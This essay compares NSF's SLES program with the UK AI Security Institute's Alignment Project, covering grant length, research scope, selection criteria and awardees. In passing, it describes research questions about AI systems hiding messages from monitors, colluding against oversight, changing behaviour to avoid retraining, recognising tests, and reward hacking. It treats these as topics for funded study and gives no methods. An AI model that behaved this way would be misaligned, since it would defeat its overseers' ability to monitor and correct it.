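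The maximum grant lengths of SLES and the Alignment Project differ by much more than 30%. The longest SLES grants lasted twice as long as the longest the institute recommended, so the estimate for a doubling is more relevant. The study provides little evidence about grants of four to six months, because the shortest grant it tested lasted two years.

#### The price of an extra year

In a second experiment, Myers and Tham offered each professor two imaginary grants. The shorter one came with a stated amount, and the professor had to name the amount that would make the longer one equally attractive. The researchers described the value of a grant with this formula:

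*value = α × A^γ × D^(1−γ)*

Here *A* is the amount of money, *D* is the grant's length in years, and *α* is how much the professor values grants in general. The weight on money is *γ* (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, and the weight on length is 1 − *γ*. They estimated *γ* at 0.767, so a 1% increase in money is worth more than three times as much to the average professor as a 1% increase in length.

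Setting the values of the two grants equal gives the amount at which a professor would accept the longer one:

*A₂ = A₁ × (D₁ ÷ D₂)^((1−γ)/γ)*

By this formula, the average professor with a Foundation project of $800,000 over three years would give up only about $67,000 for a fourth year, leaving about $733,000. For the average grant in the experiment, about $782,000 over three and a half years, an extra year was worth $57,000.

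Professors differed in how much money they would give up for an extra year. The researchers sorted them into five groups by traits that should affect the choice, and the amount ranged from about $44,000 in the group that valued money most to about $71,000 in the group that valued time most. Professors who preferred money tended to do more expensive research, find it easier to raise funds, and worry less about risk.

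Myers and Tham conclude that grant terms probably affect who applies more than how the winners work. In alignment research, a smaller but longer grant might appeal to a theorist who mostly needs time to think, and a larger but shorter one to a lab that needs computing power. If so, a funder that offers only one grant size and length also influences which disciplines apply.

This conclusion is plausible, but the survey supports it only indirectly, because the researchers asked professors what they would prefer and didn't observe who applied for real grants. Only about 3% of the people they emailed completed the survey, although the researchers found few large differences between those who answered and those who didn't. The sample also left out PhD students, independent researchers and nonprofit staff. A six-month grant is riskier for them than for a professor, who usually still has a salary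 when it ends.

#### Longer funding that tolerates failure

An older study, *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009), found much larger effects when it compared two ways of funding biomedical scientists in the US. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private funder, supports chosen scientists for about five years at a time and lets them change projects. Its first review is lenient, and scientists it drops get two more years of money while they look for other support. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) typically funded a defined project for three to five years and was much less forgiving of failure at renewal.

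The economists followed 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995. They compared them with 393 scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes, giving more weight to those who most resembled the HHMI group. HHMI's scientists published 39% more papers than expected, and nearly twice as many in the top 1% by citations. They also produced about 35% more "flops", papers that did worse than anything they had published before, and changed subjects more, so they seem to have taken more risks.

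The gap in output took four or five years to appear. If alignment research works the same way, a funder wouldn't see the benefit until after even the longest SLES project had ended.

But HHMI didn't choose its scientists at random. Its judges may have been good at spotting people who were about to try something new. The scientists also received more money, expert feedback and prestige, so the study can't show how much of the difference came from longer funding. Per dollar, they published no more than scientists funded by NIH. Azoulay and colleagues doubt that the results apply to less exceptional researchers or that a much larger program could keep up the same quality of feedback. The blog Nintil suggests the effect may be too large to be true.

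According to *The geography of novel and atypical research* (2025), Veugelers and colleagues found that early-career scientists who won European Research Council grants were more likely to do risky research than unsuccessful applicants. They found no such effect for advanced researchers. Myers and Tham, however, found that longer grants encouraged risk only among tenured professors, who tend to be older. Both results can be true, because winning a first large grant may free a young scientist to take risks even if an extra year on that grant would not.

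The studies suggest that a grant's length alone may matter less than what happens when a project fails. The Alignment Project is closer to NIH in how it treats failure. If a team couldn't finish its project, the AI Security Institute would hold a formal review, and the funders could end the grant or ask for part of the money back unless the team had valid reasons. A disproved idea might well count as a valid reason, but a cautious university would want to confirm that before signing.

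The fund also resembles HHMI in that its grantees usually have monthly calls with an expert. These calls could especially help someone new to alignment, who might otherwise spend half the grant on an approach others have already tried.

### What happens when the money ends

A funder can also start with a small grant and pay more if the work goes well. Carnehl, Ottaviani and Preusser (2024) emphasize in *Designing Scientific Grants* how effective such staged grants can be at getting researchers to use the money productively. A four-month grant makes sense as a first stage, but it is much less attractive if there is no second stage to apply for.

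SLES had only two deadlines, and NSF has since archived the call, but its grants were long enough to outlast the program. If NSF decided on the final proposals by about July 2024, as it aimed to, three-year projects could run until mid-2027 and four-year projects until mid-2028.

The Alignment Project's grantees have less time. Cummings (2026), in *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Projects*, reported in March that the fund expected to open a second round that summer. By August, the AI Security Institute had closed applications and said on its website that it was unlikely to run a similar program in 2026, which remains its latest position. The institute expects to offer further academic grants, but the page gives no date.

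A six-month project that began in February 2026, when the first awards became public, would have ended in August. Its team could ask for more money, but the institute had warned that additional funding was not guaranteed. The change also affected people who had missed the first round or been rejected in it. The institute had told rejected applicants that they could revise their proposals for a future round, and some may have spent months doing so.

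Uncertainty like this probably does the most harm to people who are new to alignment. An established alignment lab can apply to other funders it knows, but a mathematician who has just spent six months learning the subject can simply return to her old field, where she has a reputation and knows who pays for research.

#### Resolution's $160 million

Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands 160m commitment* (2026) reported in July that Coefficient Giving had committed $160 million to Resolution, an alignment nonprofit established the month before. The commitment is eight times the budget of SLES, more than four times what the Alignment Project awarded in its first round, and 32 times the $5 million grant that Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, recommended for SLES.

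Geoffrey Irving, who was the AI Security Institute's chief scientist when the Alignment Project began, leads Resolution. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* calls the grant the funder's largest ever for AI safety and explains that the funder now wants to make bigger grants and decide faster. It doesn't connect the grant with the Alignment Project's missing second round, and the timing alone isn't evidence of a link.

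Resolution's *Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a base of $108 million and another $52 million that depends on the nonprofit's hiring and its need for computing power. These terms are very different from those of a project grant. The process took six weeks from the first conversation to confirmation, while NSF allowed six months to decide on grants less than 1% of that size.

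Resolution argues that AI companies are moving so fast that alignment needs large teams working closely together, with plenty of computing power and good pay. A researcher it hires has advantages over one on a six-month project, because she doesn't have to find a host, wait for a monthly claim to be paid or apply for her own next grant.

The drawback is that one organization's leaders decide which ideas to pursue with money that could have paid for more than 250 grants of the Alignment Project's average size. A cognitive scientist in Nairobi with an unusual idea would have to persuade Resolution to hire her or to fund her from the small part of its budget that it plans to give to others. Resolution intends to use that part for shared infrastructure as well as outside research, and didn't give an amount in its announcement.

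## Writing the research scope and selection criteria

For SLES, NSF required each project to study a system with machine-learning components and to provide rigorous evidence that the system was safe. An economist at Ohio State who proves theorems about incentives could have met every eligibility rule and still had almost nothing to propose, because someone in that field doesn't normally have such a system to study.

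### The safety claim in SLES

Each applicant to SLES had to state in plain English what it would mean for the whole system to be safe, which NSF called end-to-end safety. The definition could be mathematical, with error bounds, or based on experiments.

Suppose a delivery drone uses a neural network to spot obstacles. The claim that the network recognizes 99% of obstacles describes only one component. An end-to-end claim might be that the drone stays at least two meters from people on 99.99% of flights. The applicant also had to list the environmental assumptions behind the claim, such as a working camera and winds below 30 kilometers an hour, so the drone's operator knows in advance that the guarantee doesn't hold in stronger winds.

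The applicant then needed an automated or partly automated way to measure how well the drone met the claim, and a plan to validate that method. NSF acknowledged that proving safety for every possible input may be impossible. It suggested testing with data generated systematically from realistic but pessimistic conditions. For the drone, this could mean thousands of simulated flights in gusts and poor light.

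All this had to appear in four labeled sections: Components, Rationale, Safety Plan and Validation. If one was missing, NSF returned the proposal without review.

The validation plan had to include simulation, prototyping and integration with actual systems, which could be scaled down. The larger Synergy projects also had to run experiments on an actual system. Because NSF added this requirement only for Synergy projects, it seems to have given the smaller Foundation projects more freedom. Theorists were therefore probably better off applying for a Foundation grant, which was limited to $800,000.

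### Who could write such a proposal

These requirements suit people who already build systems and test them against a specification, such as roboticists, control engineers and machine-learning researchers who study robustness. The techniques NSF gave as examples, including program analysis, simulation and verification, come mostly from computer science and statistics. The scope also included interpretability research, which studies the internal workings of trained models.

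A psychologist had fewer options. NSF counted "reliability under human error" as a kind of safety, so she could have studied how tired operators misread the drone's warnings. But she would still have needed a system and a way to test it, so she would probably have needed an engineer as a partner. The call left little room for a philosopher asking what an AI system should aim at or a political scientist studying treaties.

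The safety claim is also hardest to write for work on alignment itself. A drone's distance from a person is easy to measure, but there is no agreed way to measure whether a general-purpose assistant does what its user intends. Such work was in scope, since NSF listed unintended objectives among the failures it wanted to prevent and accepted definitions based on experiments. However, applicants had to state a precise claim at the start, even though finding the right claim might be most of the project.

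NSF also excluded work that would make systems safer mainly by making them more accurate. This was sensible, because otherwise applicants could have called almost any machine-learning project safety research.

The exclusion of work on securing systems against adversaries is harder to defend. It ruled out research on protecting a language model from people who try to trick it into giving dangerous instructions. NSF didn't give a reason, though it may have wanted to leave the subject to its computer security programs. *Learning Theory*, part of the UK AI Security Institute's (UK AISI) research agenda for the Alignment Project, lists an adversary's worst-case prompt alongside other ways a model's training can fail, such as a change in its inputs or a badly chosen reward. A researcher may well want to study these failures together, but under SLES she would have had to leave out the adversary's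 prompts.

AI control was a borderline case. Control researchers try to protect people from an AI system that may be adversarial, rather than defend the system against attackers, so the exclusion, read literally, did not cover them. But they often have one team play the AI and try to defeat the safeguards, which a reviewer could easily mistake for security research.

### An agenda arranged by discipline

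The Alignment Project's scope starts from two questions in UK AISI's *Our priority research areas*: how to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions they attempt, and how to design systems that don't attempt them. The institute divided these into questions for particular disciplines, ordered roughly from theoretical to empirical, and advised readers to go straight to their own field.

*Complexity theory* is the study of how much computation a problem requires. It matters to alignment because people may have to check the work of systems that can compute far more than they can. In debate, a proposed method, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and a less capable judge picks the winner. Complexity theorists can study which questions such a judge could decide correctly, much as they have studied how weak verifiers check proofs from powerful provers.

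*Cognitive science* is relevant to the human judges in the same method. If they favor confident speakers, an AI system trained to win debates may learn to sound confident when it is wrong. Psychologists know how to measure such biases.

*Information theory and cryptography* deal with how much information a message can carry and what it can conceal. Two AI systems might hide messages to each other in ordinary text, where a person or program monitoring them would not notice. A cryptographer could try to prove limits on how much they can hide.

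UK AISI's *Economic Theory and Game Theory* sets out the questions for economists in four areas. One is information design, the study of what a strategic party chooses to reveal. Most economic models treat that party's goals as fixed, but developers can retrain an AI system after seeing what it does. A system that knows this may behave differently to avoid being changed, and UK AISI asks how that would affect debate.

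Another area is mechanism design, the study of rules that lead self-interested parties to a good result. Here the institute starts from a 2015 result by the economist Gabriel Carroll. Suppose an employer doesn't know everything a worker could do. Carroll showed that the contract with the best guaranteed result is linear, meaning that it pays the worker a fixed share of output:

*pay = share × output*

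The worker earns more only when output rises, so even an action the employer never thought of can raise the worker's pay only by raising output. But the result assumes that no action available to the worker could severely harm the employer. An AI system might have such actions available, so UK AISI asks which arrangement would be best when the employer must give up some usefulness to lower the chance of harm.

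The other two areas are bounded rationality, which concerns decisions made with limited computing power, and open-source game theory, in which players can read some of each other's code. AI systems that can do this might make credible promises to one another, but also collude against a system meant to monitor them.

An economist who has never read an alignment paper can start from a result she knows and see which of its assumptions fails. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* explains that the institute deliberately chose areas it thinks the AI safety community underrates.

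Some fields got more detailed sections than others. UK AISI warned that more detail did not mean higher priority, because it mostly reflected what its staff and collaborators had worked on so far. Still, newcomers have a much easier start when their field's section offers a page of sample problems rather than a single paragraph.

The institute also accepted projects outside its list if they addressed either of the two main questions. It had no preference between theory and experiment, and it accepted security research that was linked to AI safety.

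When an applicant asked about international relations, governance and policy studies, the AI Security Institute answered that non-technical proposals were welcome if they fit the priorities and met the selection criteria. The first condition is hard to meet because the fund supports work on reducing the risks from misaligned systems. A study of why engineers ignore an AI monitor's warnings would probably qualify, but a history of arms-control treaties would need a convincing link to how people could control an AI system.

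### The invitation and the track record

The AI Security Institute invites newcomers to apply, but at least two of its five selection criteria favor people who already work on alignment. The relevance criterion requires a problem statement that shows a clear understanding of the challenges, and the capacity to deliver criterion is based partly on the team's track record.

The other three criteria are easier for a newcomer to meet. Feasibility depends on clear methods and a realistic timetable, which any experienced researcher can provide. She may even have an advantage on originality, since the institute wants more than incremental improvements and encourages work across disciplines. For practical use, she has to explain who would apply the findings and how.

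The invitation is compatible with the demand for a track record if a record in another field counts, which would fit an agenda arranged by discipline. The institute was less encouraging to career changers without much research experience, so the invitation seems to be aimed more at established researchers from other fields than at beginners.

When asked which criteria mattered most for the shortlist, the AI Security Institute named relevance, feasibility and practical impact, and added that proposals should be technically sound and novel. It did not mention the team, which may have reassured newcomers a little, but applications still had to pass all five criteria.

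Asking about track record was reasonable because many projects were short, the grants didn't cover training, and short applications gave reviewers little other evidence. But reviewers could have scored each idea before learning who proposed it, so that a thin record wouldn't affect their view of it.

### The cost of applying

| | SLES | Alignment Project |
|---|---|---|
| Time from opening to first deadline | 88 days | 42 days |
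| First submission | Full proposal with a project description of up to 15 pages | Three statements totaling up to 1,200 words, plus five past outputs |
| Second submission | None | Full proposal and detailed budget, from shortlisted applicants only |
| Personal help | Four program directors available for questions | A research sponsor for three or four weeks after shortlisting |
| Feedback if rejected | Copies of the reviews, without reviewers' names | No individual feedback |

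An SLES project description could be up to 7,500 words long, assuming 500 words a page, which is about six times the length of the Alignment Project's three statements. NSF also required every applicant to submit a full budget and a data management plan.

Suppose an NSF proposal takes 20 working days to write, an expression of interest takes two, and the Alignment Project's full application takes another ten. If the institute shortlists a quarter of applicants, the average applicant spends 4.5 days (2 + 0.25 × 10), while a shortlisted applicant spends 12. The two-stage process therefore saves the most time for people who are unlikely to win, and many newcomers would count themselves among them.

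The 500-word form can be harder for applicants from other fields, though. A game theorist may have to explain both her method and its connection to AI, while an alignment researcher can name a familiar problem in one sentence and use the rest of the space for the solution.

Research sponsors advise applicants on the scope, methods, risks and budget of a proposal, but only after the shortlist. Before that, the AI Security Institute published general answers to questions and would not provide individual answers that might give an unfair advantage. In SLES, a newcomer could phone a program director to ask whether her idea was in scope before writing 15 pages about it. If NSF rejected her first proposal within its six-month target, she also had the reviews and about seven weeks to revise it for the second deadline.

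Language models have since made long proposals easier to write. Northwestern University's *Chatbots are changing who wins research grants, study finds* (2026) reports that NSF and NIH proposals with more signs of language model use tended to be less distinctive and closer to recently funded work. At NIH, they were also more likely to win funding. The researchers could only speculate about why. If the pattern holds in alignment, a funder looking for underrated ideas may get more applications but less variety among them.

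### The price of a new research topic

Writing a proposal takes days or weeks, but changing research subject can take years. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) estimates how much money it takes to get scientists to switch.

He used data from NIH, which mostly runs open competitions where scientists propose their own topics. It also issues requests for applications, which set money aside for a topic NIH has chosen. If scientists respond to requests far from their usual work only when those requests offer a lot of money, the extra money shows how much funding it takes to get them to switch topics.

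Myers first measured how close each request was to a scientist's earlier papers, using an algorithm that compares the topics in two documents:

*similarity = the sum, over all topics, of (weight in document 1 × weight in document 2)*

A topic gets more weight if it appears often in the document and rarely elsewhere. Two papers about dengue vaccines therefore score higher than two papers that both mention cells.

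Myers then examined about 20.2 million pairings of a scientist with a request, and the scientist applied in roughly one of every 1,800. He estimated how the chance of applying depended on similarity, the money available and the number of rivals the scientist expected. Rivals matter because a large sum attracts more applicants, which makes it less valuable to each. Since he couldn't observe what scientists expected, he predicted the competition from how close each request was to other scientists' work.

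In one version of the model, increasing similarity by one standard deviation (a measure of spread) added 17.5 applications per 10,000 pairings, while increasing the funding by one standard deviation added about four. The American Economic Association's summary, *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), notes that the response came overwhelmingly from scientists whose work was closest to the request.

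The main estimate is that scientists need four times as much expected funding to accept a project one standard deviation further from their past work. This comes to an extra $1 million a year, according to the abstract of an earlier version, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018).

That is a high price for a small change of topic. Myers gives the example of a virologist who has tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys. For her, one standard deviation is roughly the difference between next testing a dengue vaccine in monkeys and next testing a vaccine against the monkey relative of HIV. For an economist who studies the advantages of size in drug research, it is about the difference between writing another paper on size and writing one on alliances between drug companies. By that standard, moving to research on AI debate would be very expensive.

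#### Why alignment may be cheaper to enter

The estimate may not apply to alignment. Myers points out that single pieces of biomedical lab equipment often cost more than $100,000, so a new topic can require new machines, whereas a game theorist mostly needs time. Biomedical scientists could also stay in their field and apply to NIH's large open competitions, while many theorists have no comparable source of funding to give up.

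NIH staff told Myers that they often used requests to fill gaps where the agency had no active grants. Scientists may have avoided those topics for other reasons, which would make the cost of moving look higher than it is. AI is a much more popular subject. On the other hand, the study covers only moves within biomedicine. Economists who take up AI may not need new equipment, but they would have much more to learn.

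Myers found that more productive scientists tended to pursue targeted calls, which may more than make up for the calls' extra cost.

Funders can also ask questions closer to researchers' own fields instead of paying them more to move. The AI Security Institute did this when it wrote a question about Carroll's contracts, which an economist can answer with methods she already uses. *Balancing Specialization and Adaptation in a Transforming Scientific Landscape* (2023) models how scientists divide their attention among research areas. In the model, the effort of learning a new area affects their moves, and collaborators become more important the further scientists go from their specialty. Regular calls with a research sponsor could provide some of the help a collaborator would.

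There is also some evidence that people who change direction benefit. *Become a better you* (2021) used the publication records of more than 14,000 physicists. Those who changed direction more tended to gain more scientific impact and published no more slowly than those who stayed with familiar topics. But this is a correlation, and physicists who tried a new field and failed may have left few papers in it to count.

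### An economist and a verification researcher apply

Two professors with permanent posts at Ohio State are eligible for both programs. One is an economist who studies contracts. The other works in formal verification, which means proving mathematically that software meets its specification.

The economist wants to extend Carroll's theorem to workers who can do serious harm, but the Components section of SLES requires a system. She could choose an AI agent that buys hospital supplies and claim that the expected loss from bad purchases stays below a set limit. Her assumptions would cover which accounts the agent can use. She would need software to search for purchases that break the limit, and a small working agent to test it on. This could be a good project, but a computer scientist would do most of the work, and the theorem might fill three of the 15 pages.

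The verification researcher in SLES can propose something close to what she already does, such as proving that the drone keeps its distance from people. Her main difficulty is that the neural network may be too large for a complete proof, but she could prove the claim for a limited range of conditions and support the rest with simulations. For a Synergy grant, she would also have to experiment on an actual system, such as a working drone.

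The economist's problem is already on the Alignment Project's agenda. She can use her 500 words to explain the theorem, the assumption that fails for AI and the result she hopes to prove. Her five past outputs can be papers on contracts, and the institute accepts a research paper as a deliverable. Her application is weakest on practical use, since a developer can't do much with a theorem alone. If she makes the shortlist, her sponsor could help her connect the theorem to a real method for supervising AI agents.

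In the Alignment Project, the verification researcher's drone proof is hard to fit to either of the two main questions, because the drone's software isn't attempting anything harmful. She could study code written by an AI system that its developers don't trust. The system would have to supply a proof with each program, and a simple checker would reject any program whose proof failed. This fits the first question well, and her record is strong. Reviewers would probably ask about harms that the specification leaves out, since a program can meet its specification and still leak data.

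The verification researcher would have to choose a new problem for the Alignment Project, while the economist would have to take up new methods for SLES. The verification researcher's move is probably easier, because she keeps the tools she spent years learning.

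## Checking who was funded

The Alignment Project's first round drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The UK AI Security Institute shortlisted 101 of them (about 13%), and 60 of those won grants (59%), so about 7.5% of all applications succeeded. The 13% and 7.5% figures are slightly too high because they are based on 800 applications, the minimum the institute gave.

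The number of winners is also a little uncertain, because the AI Security Institute now puts it at "over 60" on the fund's website. The earlier figure may have left out some awards that partners paid for, such as CIFAR's four. Adding those four would raise the overall success rate only to 8%.

About seven in eight applications failed at the first stage, where reviewers saw only the short expression of interest. The AI Security Institute's timetable allowed one week for this stage, from the deadline on 10 September 2025 to the results on 17 September. Reviewing 800 applications in that time would mean 160 every working day. The institute set these dates before it knew how many people would apply, so the review may well have taken longer. Still, this stage is the first place to check for any sign that reviewers were hard on newcomers.

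### Eight countries out of 42

The winning projects came from eight countries, according to the UK government. Researchers in the other 34 countries applied and won nothing, which could look like bias. But when only 7.5% of applications succeed, a country that sends just a few will usually win nothing, even if reviewers treat every country alike. For a country that sends *n* applications, the chance of winning at least one award is:

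*chance = 1 − (1 − 0.075)^n*

| Applications from the country | Chance of at least one award |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7.5% |
| 5 | 32% |
| 10 | 54% |
| 30 | 90% |

The formula is only approximate because it assumes that every application has the same chance of success and that one result doesn't affect another. In practice, proposals differ in quality, each award leaves less money for the rest, and CIFAR's share could only go to Canadian research.

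Even with these assumptions, whether eight countries is surprisingly low depends on how many applications came from each country, and the announcements give only the totals. Suppose five countries sent most of the applications and were almost certain to win something. If the other 37 sent two applications each, about five of them should win an award, for a total of about ten countries. Luck alone would produce eight or fewer about one time in five.

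If those 37 countries sent four applications each, about ten of them should win, and a total of eight or fewer would happen only about one time in 200, so luck would be a poor explanation. Reviewers might have been biased, but the proposals from those countries might also have been weaker or further from the fund's priorities. To argue that reviewers were biased, a researcher would need the number of applications from each country and an independent measure of their quality.

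### Rules for counting projects

The institute's announcement links to a full list of awardees. Two people could still get different totals from the same list unless they agree on some rules first:

- **Country:** Use the host organization's country. A Yale project that pays a team in Nairobi counts once, for the United States.
- **Type of host:** Use the host's legal form and ignore the researchers' other affiliations. Amii (2026), an AI institute in Alberta, announced Linglong Kong and Bei Jiang as its own fellows, but CIFAR listed them at the University of Alberta. A careless count could put them down as working outside a university.
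- **Discipline:** Record both the lead applicant's department and the project's main methods. A physicist who designs a new way to train neural networks is in physics by department and arguably in machine learning by method.
- **Size:** Count each project once, then repeat the count by money. One grant of £1 million is worth 20 of £50,000, so a discipline could win many projects and little of the budget.

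Ten projects that funders or hosts announced individually are enough to test these rules but too few to describe the whole portfolio. They aren't a random sample, because hosts that publicize their grants are more likely to appear. CIFAR's awards make up four of the ten.

### Ten projects from the Alignment Project

The institute chose three projects to illustrate its range. One is led by the economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, working with colleagues. They study information design and mechanism design, two of the areas on the institute's agenda for economists. Part of their project models how an AI system's behavior adapts to a user's preferences over time, and what trade-offs follow. Another part is about "memory design". Developers can decide what an AI system remembers, a control that employers don't have over workers, and the economists want to know whether this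 gives people new ways to influence what the system does.

Eva Silverstein, a theoretical physicist at Stanford, leads another project with her colleague Surya Ganguli. They are working on optimizers, the algorithms that adjust a model during training. An ordinary optimizer is like a ball that rolls downhill with friction until it stops, and which valley it will stop in is hard to predict. Silverstein and G. Bruno De Luca developed a method called Energy Conserving Descent, in which the ball never loses energy and keeps moving. Its behavior follows a known probability distribution, so researchers can calculate where it is likely to be.

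The researchers will test the method at a meaningful scale. They also hope to steer training toward complex, aligned solutions and away from simpler, misaligned ones. This goal is the part of the project most clearly about alignment, and also the most speculative. If it fails, the project could still produce a better optimizer, which would help anyone who trains AI models.

The third project is Scientist AI, which LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit, wants to make safe by design. One component tracks the source and trustworthiness of information on the web so that the system can separate facts from opinions. Another proposes hypotheses, and a third checks them. These two communicate in ordinary language that people can read, and LawZero trains the checker to act as little as possible on goals of its own.

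LawZero's founder, Yoshua Bengio, sits on the Alignment Project's advisory board. The institute says that expert reviewers and a "moderation board" assessed the full proposals, but it doesn't say whether advisory board members took part in the decisions. The overlap isn't evidence of favoritism, since Bengio is one of the best-known researchers in AI and LawZero would be a strong candidate anywhere. Anyone counting grantees carefully should still record such links, because they help show whether a fund supports people outside its existing network.

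Two more of the ten are at Stanford. The university's management science and engineering department describes their projects in *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*. Benjamin Van Roy plans to develop a general mathematical model of how training can produce a dangerously misaligned system. John Duchi, a professor of statistics and electrical engineering, leads a project on what data AI agents need to reflect people's honest preferences.

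The ELLIS Institute (2026) in Tübingen, Germany, won money to study test awareness, a model's ability to notice that someone is testing it. A model that behaves well only during tests would make those tests almost useless. The grant comes from the AI Security Institute's parent department and pays five full-time researchers for two years, so the four-to-six-month range for direct funding was flexible.

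| Project | Host | Country | Main methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanism and information design | Yale and MIT | United States | Economics |
| More predictable optimizers | Stanford | United States | Physics and machine learning |
| Mathematical model of misalignment | Stanford | United States | Mathematical modeling |
| Data on human preferences | Stanford | United States | Statistics |
| Scientist AI | LawZero | Canada | Machine learning |
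| Guarantees about groups of agents | University of Toronto | Canada | Game theory |
| Learning from simulated physics data | University of Toronto | Canada | Machine learning and physics |
| Limits of corrective training | University of Alberta | Canada | Statistics |
| Rates of rare failures | University of Alberta | Canada | Statistics |
| Test awareness | ELLIS Institute Tübingen | Germany | Machine learning |

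Eight of the ten projects are at universities. The other two are at LawZero and the ELLIS Institute. The projects' methods vary much more than their hosts do, and most of the projects depend on mathematics or statistics.

Of the 466 institutions that applied, Stanford won at least three of the 60 awards, or 5%. At the average success rate, a university would need to send about 40 applications to expect three awards, and the average institution sent fewer than two. Stanford may have sent dozens, or its proposals may have been unusually good.

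Six of the ten projects have hosts outside the United States, so SLES would have rejected them whatever their merit. This is firmer evidence about eligibility rules than any comparison of success rates, because it depends only on the text of the rules. But it doesn't mean that six in ten projects across the whole portfolio were ineligible for SLES, since CIFAR alone accounts for four of the six.

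### The first SLES awards

In its first round of SLES awards, NSF put $10.9 million into 11 projects, an average of about $990,000 each. That left about $9 million of the planned $20 million, enough for nine more projects of the same size.

Only US hosts could apply, so a count by country is pointless. The 11 funded projects are spread fairly widely within the United States, involving 15 institutions in 13 states, including Nebraska, South Carolina and Arizona as well as Massachusetts and California. The University of Pennsylvania, Berkeley and Illinois each appear twice.

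Fourteen of the 15 institutions are universities. The other is the Augusta University Research Institute in Georgia, which shares a project with the University of Nebraska–Lincoln. Judging by its name, it is part of a university too. So no independent nonprofit won in this round, although NSF's rules allowed them to apply. NSF didn't report whether any did. By contrast, most of the AI Safety Fund winners that the Frontier Model Forum announced in 2025 were not from universities.

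At least six of the SLES projects are about robots, vehicles, power systems or other autonomous machines. Researchers at Princeton are designing a supervisor that monitors a robot and steps in when necessary. A team at the University of Virginia is looking for rare but realistic traffic situations that make self-driving software fail, in order to improve the software. Most of the rest develop general methods for learning safely, such as detecting data unlike anything a system was trained on.

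Only two projects focus mainly on AI that generates text or other content, and they are the closest to alignment. A Harvard team wants mathematical assurances that systems like ChatGPT will not stray from their intended behavior. Researchers at UCLA and Illinois are developing algorithms to check and enforce limits on what such systems produce, partly to keep them in line with human values. NSF's summaries mention experts in robotics, formal methods and the theory of machine learning, but no economists, psychologists or philosophers.

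These awards cover only the first of the program's two rounds. NSF's program page links to its awards database, where anyone can look up the later awards. NSF often records a joint project as a separate award to each university, so these 11 projects could appear in the database as up to 18 awards.

### Who counts as new to alignment

Counting grantees by discipline is a poor way to check whether the AI Security Institute's invitation to newcomers worked, because an economist may have worked on alignment for years and a machine-learning researcher may be new to it.

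A workable definition of a new entrant is someone who had published no alignment research and held no alignment grant before the call opened on 30 July 2025. The cutoff matters because the call could lead people to take up the subject. In the lecture notes *Reward Learning*, for example, Van Roy (2025) calls reward hacking a chief concern of AI alignment. A system is reward hacking when it scores well on its given goal but defeats the goal's purpose. But he dated the notes 1 December 2025, almost three months after applications closed, so they can't show that he was already working on alignment when he applied.

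The next difficulty is deciding which papers count. *Symmetry Breaking in Transformers for Efficient and Interpretable Training* (Silverstein, Kunin and Shyam, 2026) proposes a small change to attention, the part of a language model that relates words to one another. Standard attention has some rotational freedom that doesn't affect the model's output. The change removes that freedom by adding a preferred direction, which helps simple, low-memory optimizers compete with more complicated ones.

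The paper came out in January 2026, so it also misses the cutoff. If it had appeared a year earlier, someone who treats all interpretability research as alignment would call Silverstein established, because the paper also aims to make models easier to interpret. A stricter judge would consider it a paper about efficient training and call her new. Two people should therefore classify each paper separately and publish how often they disagree.

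*Trends in ML/AI*, the slides for an earlier talk by Silverstein's project partner, Ganguli, lists alignment among the applications of research on how neural networks work inside. Ganguli began as a string theorist and now has posts in applied physics, neurobiology, electrical engineering and computer science. If Silverstein is new to alignment and Ganguli is not entirely new to it, a count of lead applicants alone would miss that the team is mixed. Mixed teams may be one of the better ways into the field, because the newcomer has a colleague who knows what others have already tried.

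Earlier grants are easier to date than interests, but they can be hard to find. Researchers usually name their funders at the end of a paper. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (September 2026) acknowledges both the Alignment Project and Coefficient Giving. Someone who checked only the Alignment Project's records would not know about the Coefficient Giving grant. The acknowledgements don't show which grant came first, but the start dates in the funders' records would.

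A list of people already in the field would speed up the work. Arb Research has published a review of technical AI safety with its data in a spreadsheet, so one could search it for each winner's name. Finding a name there is good evidence that the person is established, but a missing name is weaker evidence that they aren't, because Arb says the review mostly captures work one can already write a paper about and tends to miss early-stage projects.

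Based on the available evidence, two of the ten projects went to established researchers. LawZero's main purpose is to build safe AI. At the ELLIS Institute, Maksym Andriushchenko runs a group called AI Safety and Alignment, and safety is also a main subject of Jonas Geiping's and Sahar Abdelnabi's groups. Andriushchenko founded his group only in September 2025, but an institute would be unlikely to put a beginner in charge of such a group.

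Bergemann and Morris look like new entrants, since their funder, the AI Security Institute, describes them as bringing the tools of economics to alignment. A search of their earlier papers could prove this wrong. The Silverstein and Ganguli project is mixed. The announcements of the other six projects give little or no information about their leaders' earlier work, so a proper count would have to start from the leaders' publication lists.

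One team out of ten was probably new to the field, which is enough to show that the fund could reach people outside it, but is very weak evidence of how often it did.

### Why the two programs are hard to compare

The Alignment Project funded economists and SLES apparently didn't, at least in its first round. Yale and MIT could both have applied to SLES, so the economists' obstacle there would have been its scope, which required a system to study, while UK AISI's agenda had a section for economists. Differences in discipline between the two programs may therefore reflect their scope more than the Alignment Project's open eligibility rules.

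The number of awards matters as well. Suppose 3% of the fundable proposals in each program came from economists. If winners were picked at random from the fundable proposals, a program with 11 awards would have a 28% chance of funding at least one economist, while a program with 60 would have an 84% chance. The larger program would look more open to economists even though it treated them no differently.

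The Alignment Project began with £15 million, and new partners added £12 million after applications had closed. The added money did not affect who could apply, but it increased the number of grants. At the average grant of about £450,000, the original sum would have paid for about 33 projects and the additional money for about 27. OpenAI's £5.6 million alone was enough for about 12. Without the new partners, the success rate would have been closer to 4%, and grants would probably have gone to fewer countries.

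The last SLES deadline, in January 2024, was also about 20 months before the Alignment Project's, and AI attracted a lot of new interest in between. An economist who ignored SLES in 2023 might have applied to an identical program in 2025.

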